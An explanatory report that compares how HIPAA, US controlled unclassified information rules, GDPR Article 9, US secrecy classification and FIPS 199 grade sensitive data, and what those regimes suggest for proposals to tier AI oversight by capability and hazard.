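# Data sensitivity tiers as a model for graded oversight of AI capabilities

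## What does it mean to grade AI oversight by sensitivity?

Under graded oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a developer's duties grow with the harm its model could do. The developer of a small model that helps schoolchildren practise French might have no special duties. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might need outside testing before release, protection against theft, and checks on who uses it. Rules for data have worked roughly this way for decades. Hospitals guard a patient's diagnosis more closely than the cafeteria menu, and governments restrict access to war plans but publish press releases.

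AI already has schemes of this kind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, and many companies have written policies for their frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability (each law defines the term differently). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies as they stood in 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The shared elements include capability thresholds and security for model weights. A capability threshold is the point at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and call for new protections. Model weights are the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model.

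### The parts of a classification system

A classification system needs an object to sort and a threshold, the test that decides whether the object enters a category or a higher level. Someone applies this test and records the result as a label. The label requires safeguards, such as encryption, testing or restricted access, and the system needs a way to change the label later. The table shows these parts for US secrecy rules and for *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes sorting AI systems by who may use them.

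| Part | US national security information | Toh and Jain's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Information that the US government owns, produces or controls | AI models and the software agents that run on them |
| Threshold | How much damage to national security disclosure could cause | The highest tier that any of four measures indicates: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record |
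| Who applies it | An official with the authority to classify | An independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute |
| Label | Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | Tier 1 (learning), Tier 2 (exploration) or Tier 3 (frontier) |
| Safeguards | Security clearance, a need to know, secure storage | From anonymous use at Tier 1 to vetted organisations and full logging at Tier 3 |
| Way to change it | Declassification on a set date or after a review | A provisional move up one tier until the developer supplies evidence of safety |

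When a threshold is vague, the outcome depends on who applies it. US rules for risky biology experiments have scientists judge whether a more infectious pathogen is "reasonably anticipated". Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticise that wording in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and want objective rules that treat similar cases alike. Yet their own proposal, which sorts data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels, uses the same phrase in its definitions and leaves a future expert board to turn it into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. It is evidently hard to write a threshold that needs no judgement, even when that is the aim.

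Graded oversight also requires choosing who assigns the tiers. Developers can assign tiers to their own models, as they do now, which is quick but leaves nobody outside the company to verify the result. Regulators can fix thresholds in law, but Toh and Jain call this authoritative but slow and coarse, and prefer an independent body that certifies each assignment against published tests. Bloomfield and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of biology. The US National Institutes of Health is the world's largest funder of basic research and has also run much of the oversight of that research, leaving many decisions to committees at the institutions that do it. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer a neutral arbiter that doesn't fund scientists and isn't hostile to them.

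Data can also keep a label they should not have. NIH committees that screen requests for human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have little or no chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing does so much good during an outbreak that the same data should be labeled differently.

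### Categories and tiers

A category is a class of things defined by a rule, with no ranking implied. Health data is one category, and AI systems that recognise faces could be another. A tier is one level in a ranked series, where each higher level carries stricter duties. Secret is a tier above Confidential, and Toh and Jain's Tier 3 is a tier above their Tier 2.

Most data law does not rank data on a scale from trivial to intimate. The US health privacy law HIPAA, for example, mainly separates protected health information (PHI) from everything else. Identifiable health information counts as PHI when a hospital, an insurer or another organisation covered by the law holds it. HIPAA gives largely the same protection to a record of a sprained ankle and a record of an HIV infection.

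The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all personal data. Its Article 9 forbids processing special category data, such as data about health or religion, unless an exception applies. Article 9 does not rank these categories, so the same prohibition covers trade union membership and genetic data.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It is handled as either Basic or Specified. For Specified information, agencies follow the instructions in the underlying law, regulation or policy, which may be stricter than the Basic rules or just different.

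Confidential, Secret and Top Secret are ordered levels. An official classifies information by whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, and the safeguards become stricter with each higher level.

Any single line between what is protected and what isn't could be called a two-tier system. Adding more tiers requires a further judgement about how much protection each thing inside the line needs. Data law therefore offers limited lessons, because experience with HIPAA and Article 9 is evidence about how well people can draw and hold one line. The closest precedent for ranked levels in the handling of information is government secrecy.

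### Where the AI proposals found their models

The AI proposals took their graded levels largely from laboratories and nuclear sites. US biosafety levels run from BSL-1, for work with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for deadly agents such as the Ebola virus, and each level requires more containment than the one below. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, loosely based its AI Safety Levels on them in 2023.

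*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, adds nuclear facilities to the comparison. Each nuclear hazard category has its own required safeguards, while AI, according to the proposal, has "no common measuring stick". Federal agencies would have six months to develop one, modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories and the biosafety levels. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The proposal does not describe the levels themselves, so the nuclear comparison so far shows only how a rule could be structured.

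The comparison with health records entered discussions of AI oversight through biological training data, the genetic sequences and laboratory measurements from which specialised AI models learn. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework to govern some of these data in the same way as sensitive health records. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a narrower endorsement, in which more than 100 researchers backed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

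The names of Bloomfield and colleagues' five levels resemble those of the biosafety levels, but they say the two systems are otherwise unrelated. From health data, they mainly borrow the safeguards. In a trusted research environment, such as England's OpenSAFELY for medical records, approved researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results come out. These environments grade records by how easily someone could identify the patient. That scale doesn't work for data about viruses, so Bloomfield and colleagues had to rank each kind of data by the abilities an AI model might learn from it.

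### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something an AI model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. A hazard is the kind and size of harm that a capability or a piece of data could cause. Risk is hazard weighted by how likely the harm is, given who has access and which safeguards exist.

The hazard of a hospital's list of HIV patients is that those patients could be exposed. That hazard is the same whether the list is on an encrypted drive or a public website, but the risk is far higher on the website. An AI model's skill at finding flaws in software is a capability, and one of its hazards is the shutdown of a city's water supply. The risk depends on whether everyone can use the model or only the engineers who repair the flaws.

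If a regulator sorts models by risk, a dangerous model with good safeguards lands in a low tier, where its developer no longer has to keep the safeguards that made its risk low. Sorting models by hazard, or how dangerous they are without safeguards, avoids this problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is imprecise about this distinction because it defines its levels by hazard but ties the strength of protections to a model's risk. Toh and Jain are more careful about it. In their scheme, a harmless declared purpose cannot lower the tier that a system's capability requires, and a good safety record only widens access within that tier.

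Nobody can directly measure how hazardous a model is, so regulators often rely on a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the hazard itself. Data rules also use proxies. HIPAA generally lets an organisation treat records as anonymous once it has removed eighteen listed identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers. Checking for those identifiers takes the place of the harder task of working out whether anyone could still identify the patient.

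For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ operations, or 6 × 10²⁴. This is a little below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

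A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But as algorithms improve, a given capability requires less compute. Toh and Jain therefore use compute only to set a model's minimum tier, so a model trained with little compute can still be placed in a higher one.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a specified capability. Testers might see whether the model can break into a deliberately weak computer network, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory problem with and without its help. Such tests measure the hazard more directly than compute does, but they cost more and need a working model. Toh and Jain rank ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, between compute and dangerous-capability evaluations in both cost and fidelity. Benchmark questions can leak into training data, and the best models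 eventually answer nearly all of them. Toh and Jain would give dangerous-capability evaluations the most weight in setting the boundary of the frontier tier.

### Two ways to misplace a boundary

Coverage is overbroad when strict duties apply to things that pose little hazard. Examples are stamping a newspaper article Secret or requiring outside testing for a small AI model that tutors students in French. Coverage is underinclusive when those duties don't apply to hazardous things. HIPAA mostly does not cover the health details in a fitness app, and a compute threshold would miss a small model that had learned dangerous skills from data about viruses.

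Toh and Jain warn against giving unrestricted access to every gain in capability, and also against using worry about frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk. Bloomfield and colleagues guard against restricting too much by leaving the vast majority of biological data in a bottom level with no restrictions.

Lowering a single threshold tends to catch more harmless cases, while raising it tends to let more hazardous ones through. Grading is supposed to ease this trade-off by placing intermediate duties on intermediate cases. The test of a graded scheme is therefore whether it matches duties to hazard better than a single threshold would, or than the same rules for every model would.

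A made-up scale shows how adding tiers could help or hurt. Suppose hazard and duties both run from 0 to 10 and match perfectly when they are equal. A single line at 5, with no duties below it and full duties above, gives a model at 4 four points too few and a model at 6 four points too many. Adding a middle tier, with duties of 5 for hazards between 2.5 and 7.5, reduces both errors to one point. That gain depends on evaluators being able to tell neighbouring levels apart. If they score a model at 6 when its true hazard is 9, the single line still gives it full duties, but the three-tier scheme gives it duties of 5, which is four points too few.

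## How do HIPAA, CUI and GDPR decide which data are sensitive?

HIPAA, the CUI rules and GDPR's Article 9 protect a record based on who holds it or what category it falls into, so nobody has to estimate how much harm its release would do. Under HIPAA, a hospital checks whether the law covers its kind of organisation. Under the CUI rules, a federal employee looks for the record's category in a public registry, and under Article 9, a European company checks a list in the regulation. Officials do estimate harm under two other US systems, one for classified information and one for federal computers, and both have ranked levels.

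### HIPAA starts from the holder

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, largely so that workers could keep health insurance between jobs and insurers could process claims electronically. Its privacy rules still apply to the organisations involved in medical billing. According to the *Applicability* section of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, HIPAA binds "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert claims from one electronic format to another, and healthcare providers who send health information electronically as part of a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. A psychotherapist who takes only cash and files no electronic claims isn't a covered entity, even if the session notes are intimate.

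HIPAA's rules also apply to business associates, which are companies that handle patients' information on a covered entity's behalf, such as a hospital's billing contractor or the cloud company that stores its records. A data broker that obtains the same facts elsewhere generally has no duties under it.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the privacy rule, knew about this gap. *HIPAA Regulations*, a compilation by the law firm Bricker Graydon, reprints the department's reply to public comments. In it, HHS acknowledged that many organisations use identifiable health information, but said the statute limited its jurisdiction to the covered entities. The boundary therefore reflects the limit of the department's legal power, not a finding that health data are harmless in other hands.

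PHI includes identifiable information about a person's past, present or future health, their care, and payment for that care, whether it is on paper, electronic or spoken. Whether information held by a hospital counts as PHI also depends on the role in which the hospital holds it. A nurse's diabetes diagnosis is PHI in the chart the hospital keeps on her as a patient, but not in the personnel file it keeps on her as an employee.

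HIPAA treats a few kinds of PHI more strictly than the rest. Anyone other than the therapist usually needs the patient's specific authorisation to see separate notes on counselling sessions, and most health insurers may not use genetic information to set premiums. Otherwise hospitals grade access by job, so a receptionist and a surgeon see different parts of the same file. Under the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital must identify which staff need PHI and which categories they need. It may not use or disclose a whole medical record unless it can justify needing all of it.

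### Two routes out of HIPAA and a halfway point

A hospital can also take a record out of HIPAA's coverage by making it anonymous in either of the two ways set out in the regulation (45 CFR 164.514).

One way for a hospital to de-identify a patient's records under HIPAA is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These identifiers include names, email addresses, social security numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The eighteenth kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

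The rule sets numerical cut-offs for places and dates. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a zip code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and otherwise it must replace them with 000. It may keep the year of a date but must remove the day and month. Because very old people are few, the hospital groups everyone aged 90 or over together and deletes even the year of birth if it would reveal such an age.

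A clerk can apply most of this without training in statistics, but the list takes little account of the rest of the record. A diagnosis is not one of the named identifiers, so if only three people in a state have a disease, their records could remain almost intact after the deletions. Only the catch-all and the actual-knowledge condition could then prevent their release.

The other route relies on an expert in statistical methods, who must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. A dataset with exact admission dates, which the list of identifiers would rule out, might pass if the expert has blurred other details enough. But the Network for Public Health Law (2020) points out that no uniform standard defines "very small", so two qualified experts could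 disagree about the same dataset. The regulation sets no expiry date for the finding, though some experts add one because the risk changes over time.

A limited data set falls between full PHI and anonymous data. A hospital creates one by removing sixteen direct identifiers, such as names, street addresses and telephone numbers, but may keep full dates, towns and zip codes. The result is still PHI, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or its healthcare operations, and only with a recipient who signs a data use agreement. The recipient must promise to safeguard the data, report any misuse, bind its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

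HIPAA therefore has three tiers, with lighter duties at each step: the full record, the limited data set and anonymous data. As in the trusted research environments for medical records, the tiers are based on how easily someone could identify the patient, not on how much harm identification would cause.

### CUI starts from existing law

Before 2010, federal agencies invented their own labels for documents that were sensitive but not secret. In Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2010), President Obama called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and complained that agencies often hid their labelling policies from the public. He ordered a single set of categories to replace them. Each agency had 180 days to review its labels and send the National Archives a list of proposed categories, with the law, regulation or government-wide policy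 behind each one. Agencies were to leave information out of the system if there was significant doubt about whether it belonged there.

Under the order, the National Archives must accept as CUI any unclassified information that an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It can only settle conflicts between categories and choose the markings. Whoever wrote the underlying law decided whether the information was dangerous enough to protect, and those laws come from different decades and different committees of Congress. The resulting registry has more than a hundred categories, from tax returns to the locations of archaeological sites.

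The CUI registry is public and must cite the legal basis for each category, according to the copy of the rule in CustomsMobile's *The CUI Registry* (2016). Only the categories in the registry count as CUI, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. An official cannot make a document outside those categories CUI just because it looks sensitive.

The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) reproduces 32 CFR Part 2002, which contains the detailed definition. Whether information is CUI depends on both its kind and its origin. The government, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created or possessed the information. If a company draws a pump for the Navy, the drawing can be CUI. A drawing of a similar pump that the company designed for commercial customers is not CUI while it stays in the company's systems, because it neither came from the government nor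 was made for it.

The test for what kind of information qualifies is fairly broad. A law need only permit an agency to protect the information, and it can do so indirectly, for instance by exempting the information from a disclosure requirement. However, an agency cannot rely on its general power to run its own affairs.

The Basic rules are the same for every Basic category, and they also apply to anything the instructions for Specified information leave out. If a statute restricts who may read a document but doesn't cover how to store it, the agency follows the statute on access and the Basic rules on storage.

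The employee who designates a document as CUI must make recipients aware of its status. Marking a document that doesn't qualify can count as misuse, as can careless handling. The mark doesn't determine whether the public may see the document, because the order doesn't affect disclosure laws such as the Freedom of Information Act.

The CUI rules bind federal agencies directly, but contractors only through their agreements with agencies. The technical requirements for contractors' own computers come from NIST Special Publication 800-171. Its second revision has 110 requirements, such as restricting who can log in, encrypting stored files and planning for security incidents. The same 110 apply to a contractor's system that holds CUI, whatever the documents contain.

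### The Pentagon's contractor levels

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, built a tiered scheme on the CUI category. The scheme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), checks whether contractors meet their security requirements. The lowest tier covers federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government supplies or a contractor produces under a contract, except simple details such as those needed for payment. The table shows the levels described in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* by ND-ISAC, the defence industry's body for sharing security information, and the scheme's status after a suspension in July 2026.

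| Level | Information | Security requirements | Original checks | Checks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | Yearly self-assessment | Yearly self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI | 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Self-assessment or an outside assessor, depending on the contract | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed yearly |
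| 3 | CUI in the programmes that most need protection | Level 2 plus selected requirements from SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Not required of contractors |

The category of the information determines whether a contract needs Level 1 or Level 2, but moving from Level 2 to Level 3 requires a judgement about the programme. Pentagon guidance from January 2025 advised officials to consider whether the CUI concerns advanced or unique technology, and whether a large amount of it is held in a single computer system. A document can therefore fall under a Level 3 contract because of the other CUI stored in the same system.

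The scheme's first phase began with self-assessments on 10 November 2025. The second phase, which would have made wider use of outside assessors, was due a year later, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that officials were told to remove the requirements for outside assessment at Level 2 and government assessment at Level 3 from new solicitations and existing contracts. According to the department, the scheme may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 during the pause.

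The suspension removed much of the independent checking but left the categories and most of the safeguards unchanged. Contractors still have to protect the information under an older contract clause, and the Department of War carries out some assessments of its own.

The levels may change again. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Contractors complained about costs for small firms and about agencies that mark CUI inconsistently. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, mentions clearer marking, a move to the third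 revision of SP 800-171 and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had approved none of these by the end of October.

### GDPR's closed list

GDPR has applied since May 2018 and, unlike US law, covers almost any organisation that processes personal data, whether a hospital, a shop or a dating app. Article 9(1) lists the special categories of personal data.

The GDPR's list of special category data covers personal data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A template that software extracts from a photograph of a face to recognise the person is special category data, but the photograph itself does not qualify merely because it shows a face.

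The list is closed, so a regulator cannot add bank balances or location histories because they seem just as intimate. (Criminal convictions have their own rules in Article 10.) Courts can still read the existing categories broadly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not on the list, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing it fell under Article 9. In 2024 the court held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription.

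Article 9(2) has ten exceptions, and they do much of the practical work:

- the person has given explicit consent;
- employment or social security law requires the processing;
- someone's life is at stake and the person cannot consent;
- a political, religious or trade union body is handling data about its own members;
- the person has plainly made the data public;
- a court case or legal claim needs the data;
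- a law allows the processing for a substantial public interest;
- a doctor or health service needs the data to provide care;
- public health requires it, for example during an epidemic;
- the data serve archives, research or statistics, with safeguards.

Most exceptions carry further conditions, and an organisation also needs one of the legal grounds that GDPR requires for all personal data. Anyone who processes special category data on a large scale must assess the likely effects on people beforehand and will usually have to appoint a data protection officer. Article 9(4) also lets each EU country add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, and some have done so.

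Lawmakers chose the list mainly to prevent discrimination and persecution. In the Netherlands during the Second World War, population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. The first binding international treaty on data protection, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, gave special protection to data about racial origin, political opinions, religious and other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. The EU's 1995 data protection directive added trade union membership, and GDPR added genetic data, certain biometric data and sexual orientation. GDPR's preamble says such data need special protection because processing them could create significant risks to fundamental rights. This helps explain why the list includes union membership, which an employer or a government can use to punish someone, but not credit card numbers, which are more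 useful to a thief.

Experts disagreed from the start about whether such a list made sense. The group that drafted the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines considered criteria such as the risk of discrimination but could not find any set of data that everyone regarded as sensitive, and its guidelines contain no list. The drafters of Convention 108 accepted that harm usually depends on the context in which people use data, but argued that some kinds of data are so likely to lead to violations of people's rights that they need special protection in every context. GDPR follows the convention, though the exceptions in Article 9(2) take some of the context into account.

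### Two ladders of expected damage

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines three levels of classification for US government information, based on the damage expected from disclosure. An official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

Several conditions come before that estimate. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates may classify information. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also concern one of eight subjects, including military plans, intelligence activities, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify information merely to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

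If an official has significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, the order requires it to stay unclassified. If the doubt is about the level, the lower one applies, so information that might be Secret or Top Secret becomes Secret. The order doesn't quantify the "serious" damage that makes information Secret or the "exceptionally grave" damage that makes it Top Secret, so careful officials could still place the same cable at different levels.

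FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, covers federal information and the computer systems that hold it, except national security systems. Officials separately rate the harm that would result if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (a loss of integrity) and if nobody could reach it (a loss of availability). Each rating is low if the effect on the agency's work, its assets or individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

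A system usually holds several kinds of information. For each of the three qualities, it takes the highest rating of anything it holds. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three results to set the system's overall level, which determines the starting set of safeguards. If *r(i, q)* is the rating of information type *i* on quality *q*, then:

overall level = the maximum of *r(i, q)* over all types *i* and all three qualities *q*

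Suppose a federal agency runs a hospital computer that holds the cafeteria menu and live readings from bedside heart monitors. Officials might rate the readings moderate for confidentiality but high for integrity and availability, because a false or missing reading could kill a patient. They would rate the menu low on all three. The system's ratings are moderate, high and high, so its overall level is high. The menu receives the same protection as the readings unless the agency moves it to another computer.

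This rule favours the higher rating, while Executive Order 13526 favours the lower one, but they address different problems. The order applies when an official is unsure how to classify one piece of information, whereas FIPS 199 covers a system whose contents have different ratings. Secrecy rules treat mixed documents in much the same way as FIPS 199, so a document with one Top Secret paragraph is Top Secret as a whole.

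The CUI rules require at least moderate confidentiality protection on the FIPS 199 scale for every category of Basic information, whatever harm a particular document could do. An agency may apply a higher level internally or by agreement with a recipient, but cannot otherwise impose it on outsiders, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile.

### One heart-rate record, four holders

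Suppose a wristband recorded that Anna Weber, aged 62, had a resting heart rate of 48 beats per minute on 4 May 2026. The record also contains her email address and the wristband's serial number. The table shows which rules would normally apply to the same record in four places.

| Holder | HIPAA | CUI | GDPR Article 9 | FIPS 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Yes | Only if it holds the record for a federal agency | No | No |
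| US consumer app | Only if it works for a covered entity | No | Only if it serves people in the EU | No |
| US federal health agency | Only if the agency is a covered entity | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU consumer app | No | No | Yes | No |

At the hospital, the record is PHI. To publish it as anonymous data, the hospital could delete Weber's name, email address and serial number and shorten the date to 2026. The record would then describe only a 62-year-old with a heart rate of 48. Researchers studying whether hot nights raise heart rates would need the exact date and the town, so they would ask for a limited data set and sign the agreement.

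If Weber bought the wristband herself and the company behind its app holds the record, HIPAA doesn't apply. Nor does it cover a copy she downloads from the hospital into the app, because the company isn't subject to HIPAA. But if the hospital hires the same company to monitor its patients, the company becomes a business associate and the readings it collects for the hospital are PHI. Other US laws cover some of what HIPAA doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an app that deceives its users, and Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers vital signs.

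A federal agency would treat the record as CUI because federal privacy law requires agencies to protect such records and the CUI registry has a category for health information. HIPAA may also apply, depending on the agency. A Veterans Affairs hospital provides care and is a covered entity, while a research agency that collects heart rates for a study may not be. The FIPS 199 rating depends on how the record is used. In a research archive, officials might rate it moderate for confidentiality and low for availability, because a day's delay in getting the data would do little harm to a study. If the record were used for live monitoring, the availability rating would be high.

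In the EU app, the record is almost certainly health data. GDPR's preamble includes information on a person's "physiological or biomedical state" from any source, so a wristband reading counts as much as a cardiologist's. The app would most likely need Weber's explicit consent. Deleting HIPAA's eighteen identifiers would not automatically free the company from GDPR, which applies as long as someone has means reasonably likely to identify her. A US company that offers its app to people in the EU must follow the same rules for those users.

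None of the four holders would mark the record Secret. But if the wristband belonged to a foreign president and a US spy had obtained the reading, an official might classify it because its release could expose the spy.

### Three ways of drawing a line

Weber's heart rate is the same in every row of the table, which makes it easier to see what each rule depends on.

Whether HIPAA protects data depends mainly on who holds them. An organisation can usually tell whether the law applies to it without examining its records, and the regulator knows whom to inspect. But data can move to a new holder that does not have the same duties. CUI has a similar test, since the information must come from the government or from work done for it. An AI law that applied only to companies above a certain revenue would also depend on the holder, and would not cover a small company that obtained a large company's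 model.

GDPR's Article 9 and the CUI registry list the kinds of data they treat as sensitive. Lawmakers judge the hazard once for a whole class of data, and everyone else only has to decide whether a record belongs to that class. This makes the rule more predictable, and it covers the same health data whether they are in a hospital or an app. However, a harmless record is protected because of its class, while a new kind of hazardous data is unprotected until lawmakers add it or a court interprets an existing category more broadly. HIPAA also has a list, of eighteen identifiers, but it is used to determine when protection ends.

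Executive Order 13526 and FIPS 199 set sensitivity levels by expected harm. Officials can consider each case individually, so two documents on the same subject can end up at different levels. But this approach requires people who can judge the damage in advance, and an instruction for when they are unsure. The AI proposals that grade models by hazard have the same two requirements.

Real regimes combine these methods. Under Executive Order 13526, an official estimates damage only if the government controls the information and its subject is on the list of eight. In the Pentagon's scheme, the category of the information separates Level 1 from Level 2, and officials' judgement of what most needs protection separates Level 2 from Level 3. A test of who holds the information, or a list, can exclude most things with little effort, so officials need to estimate harm, which is harder, only for what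 remains.

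## How well have data categories matched the harm they target?

No study seems to have measured how well HIPAA, Article 9 or US secrecy rules match the harm they target. Such a study would have to draw a random sample of the records a rule covers and the records it leaves out, then estimate how much damage each could do. The available evidence comes from audits of small samples, court rulings, legal settlements and researchers' attempts to identify people in anonymized records. It shows that the rules cover some records that could do little damage and miss some that could do a lot, but it seldom shows how common these errors are.

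### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

US officials have long complained that the government classifies too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification was excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Both figures were impressions rather than counts.

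Reviews of actual documents have found lower rates. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, read 111 classified documents from the office of the Secretary of Defense. It questioned the classification of 29 of them (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92. The same year the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, sampled 1,353 of more than 25,000 records that agencies had pulled from the Archives' open shelves as still secret. ISOO judged 24% of the sample clearly unsuitable for classification and another 12% questionable.

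Neither sample represents the whole government. Agencies had picked out the withdrawn records because they looked sensitive, so unnecessary secrecy could be more common in ordinary classified files. There is also evidence of too little secrecy, because ISOO judged that the other 64% still met the standard for secrecy, yet anyone visiting the Archives had been able to read them.

Incentives explain much of the overclassification. Officials may lose their careers for leaving a damaging document unclassified but rarely suffer for marking a harmless one Secret. Under Executive Order 13526, officials are supposed to choose the lower level when in doubt, but the order doesn't change these incentives. Errors also spread because anyone who repeats classified information in a new document has to carry over its label. For 2016, ISOO counted about 39,000 original classification decisions and about 55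 million that carried over existing ones.

### Missing and excessive marks on CUI

Audits of CUI have mostly counted missing marks, which are little evidence of whether agencies protect too much. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covered ten Pentagon organisations and three contractors. Auditors sampled 300 of the 5,527 documents that nine of the Pentagon organisations had supplied as containing CUI. They did not ask the tenth, US Space Command, for documents because it had no CUI programme at the time. Of the 300 documents, 139 (46%) lacked a CUI header and footer, and 145 (48%) lacked a designation block, which names the originating office and the category.

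Results varied widely between organisations. All 44 documents from one Army command lacked both marks, partly because its document registry still offered only the older label "For Official Use Only". At the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, just one document in 36 lacked a header and footer. The auditors started from documents that organisations had already identified as CUI, so they could not determine how many harmless documents carried the label.

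For *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General gathered more than 100 sensitive documents from four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine and sorted them into 40 types. Only 12 types had the CUI designation block, and all 12 restricted who could receive the document. Eight of them allowed only federal employees, or only federal employees and contractors, which by definition excludes Congress.

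The inspectors said that staff may have chosen these restrictions by default. The Pentagon's training course listed "None" as an option without explaining when to use it, and one training aid wrongly suggested that the restricted documents could go to Congress. The inspectors didn't draw a firmer conclusion because the sample was small and some documents about arms shipments may have needed tight limits.

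In their own checks, Pentagon organisations reported a missing block on only 9% of more than 48,000 documents from 2023, compared with 48% in the inspector general's audit. The samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to justify caution about any scheme in which organisations grade themselves. ISOO wrote in 2022 that the CUI programme's complexity "has crippled its implementation". An audit for the NARA Office of Inspector General (2024), the National Archives' watchdog, made six recommendations for improving ISOO's own oversight.

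### When an inference counts as sensitive data

In Europe, interpretation has broadened what Article 9 covers, though its list of categories has stayed the same. In its 2022 ruling on Lithuanian officials' partners (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "revealing" to include data from which someone could work out a person's sexual orientation by comparison or deduction.

In 2023 the court applied similar reasoning to online tracking, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21). A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's site can reveal a protected trait, so Meta may be processing special category data when it links the visit to a user's account. This applies even if the inference is wrong or Meta did not want to draw it. The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive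 item brings the whole set under the prohibition, much as one Top Secret paragraph makes a whole document Top Secret.

The 2024 pharmacy ruling (C-21/23) removed the need for certainty about whose health the data concerns. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not consented to the processing of health data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the court, thought the orders revealed too little to count as health data, since people also buy medicines for relatives. The court held that they were health data even if the medicine was only probably for the customer.

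The court has set no minimum probability, and that is a problem for ordinary purchases. Suppose 1% of a supermarket's customers have coeliac disease. If 90% of them buy gluten-free bread, and 5% of everyone else does too, then the share of buyers with the disease is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Buying gluten-free bread raises the probability that a shopper has coeliac disease from 1% to 15%, although most buyers don't have it. Classifying the receipts as health data would also bring in much of what any shop records. Excluding them would let an advertiser reach most coeliac patients without using anything the law calls health data. Wherever the court draws the line, the category will be overbroad, underinclusive or some of each.

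### Health data outside HIPAA

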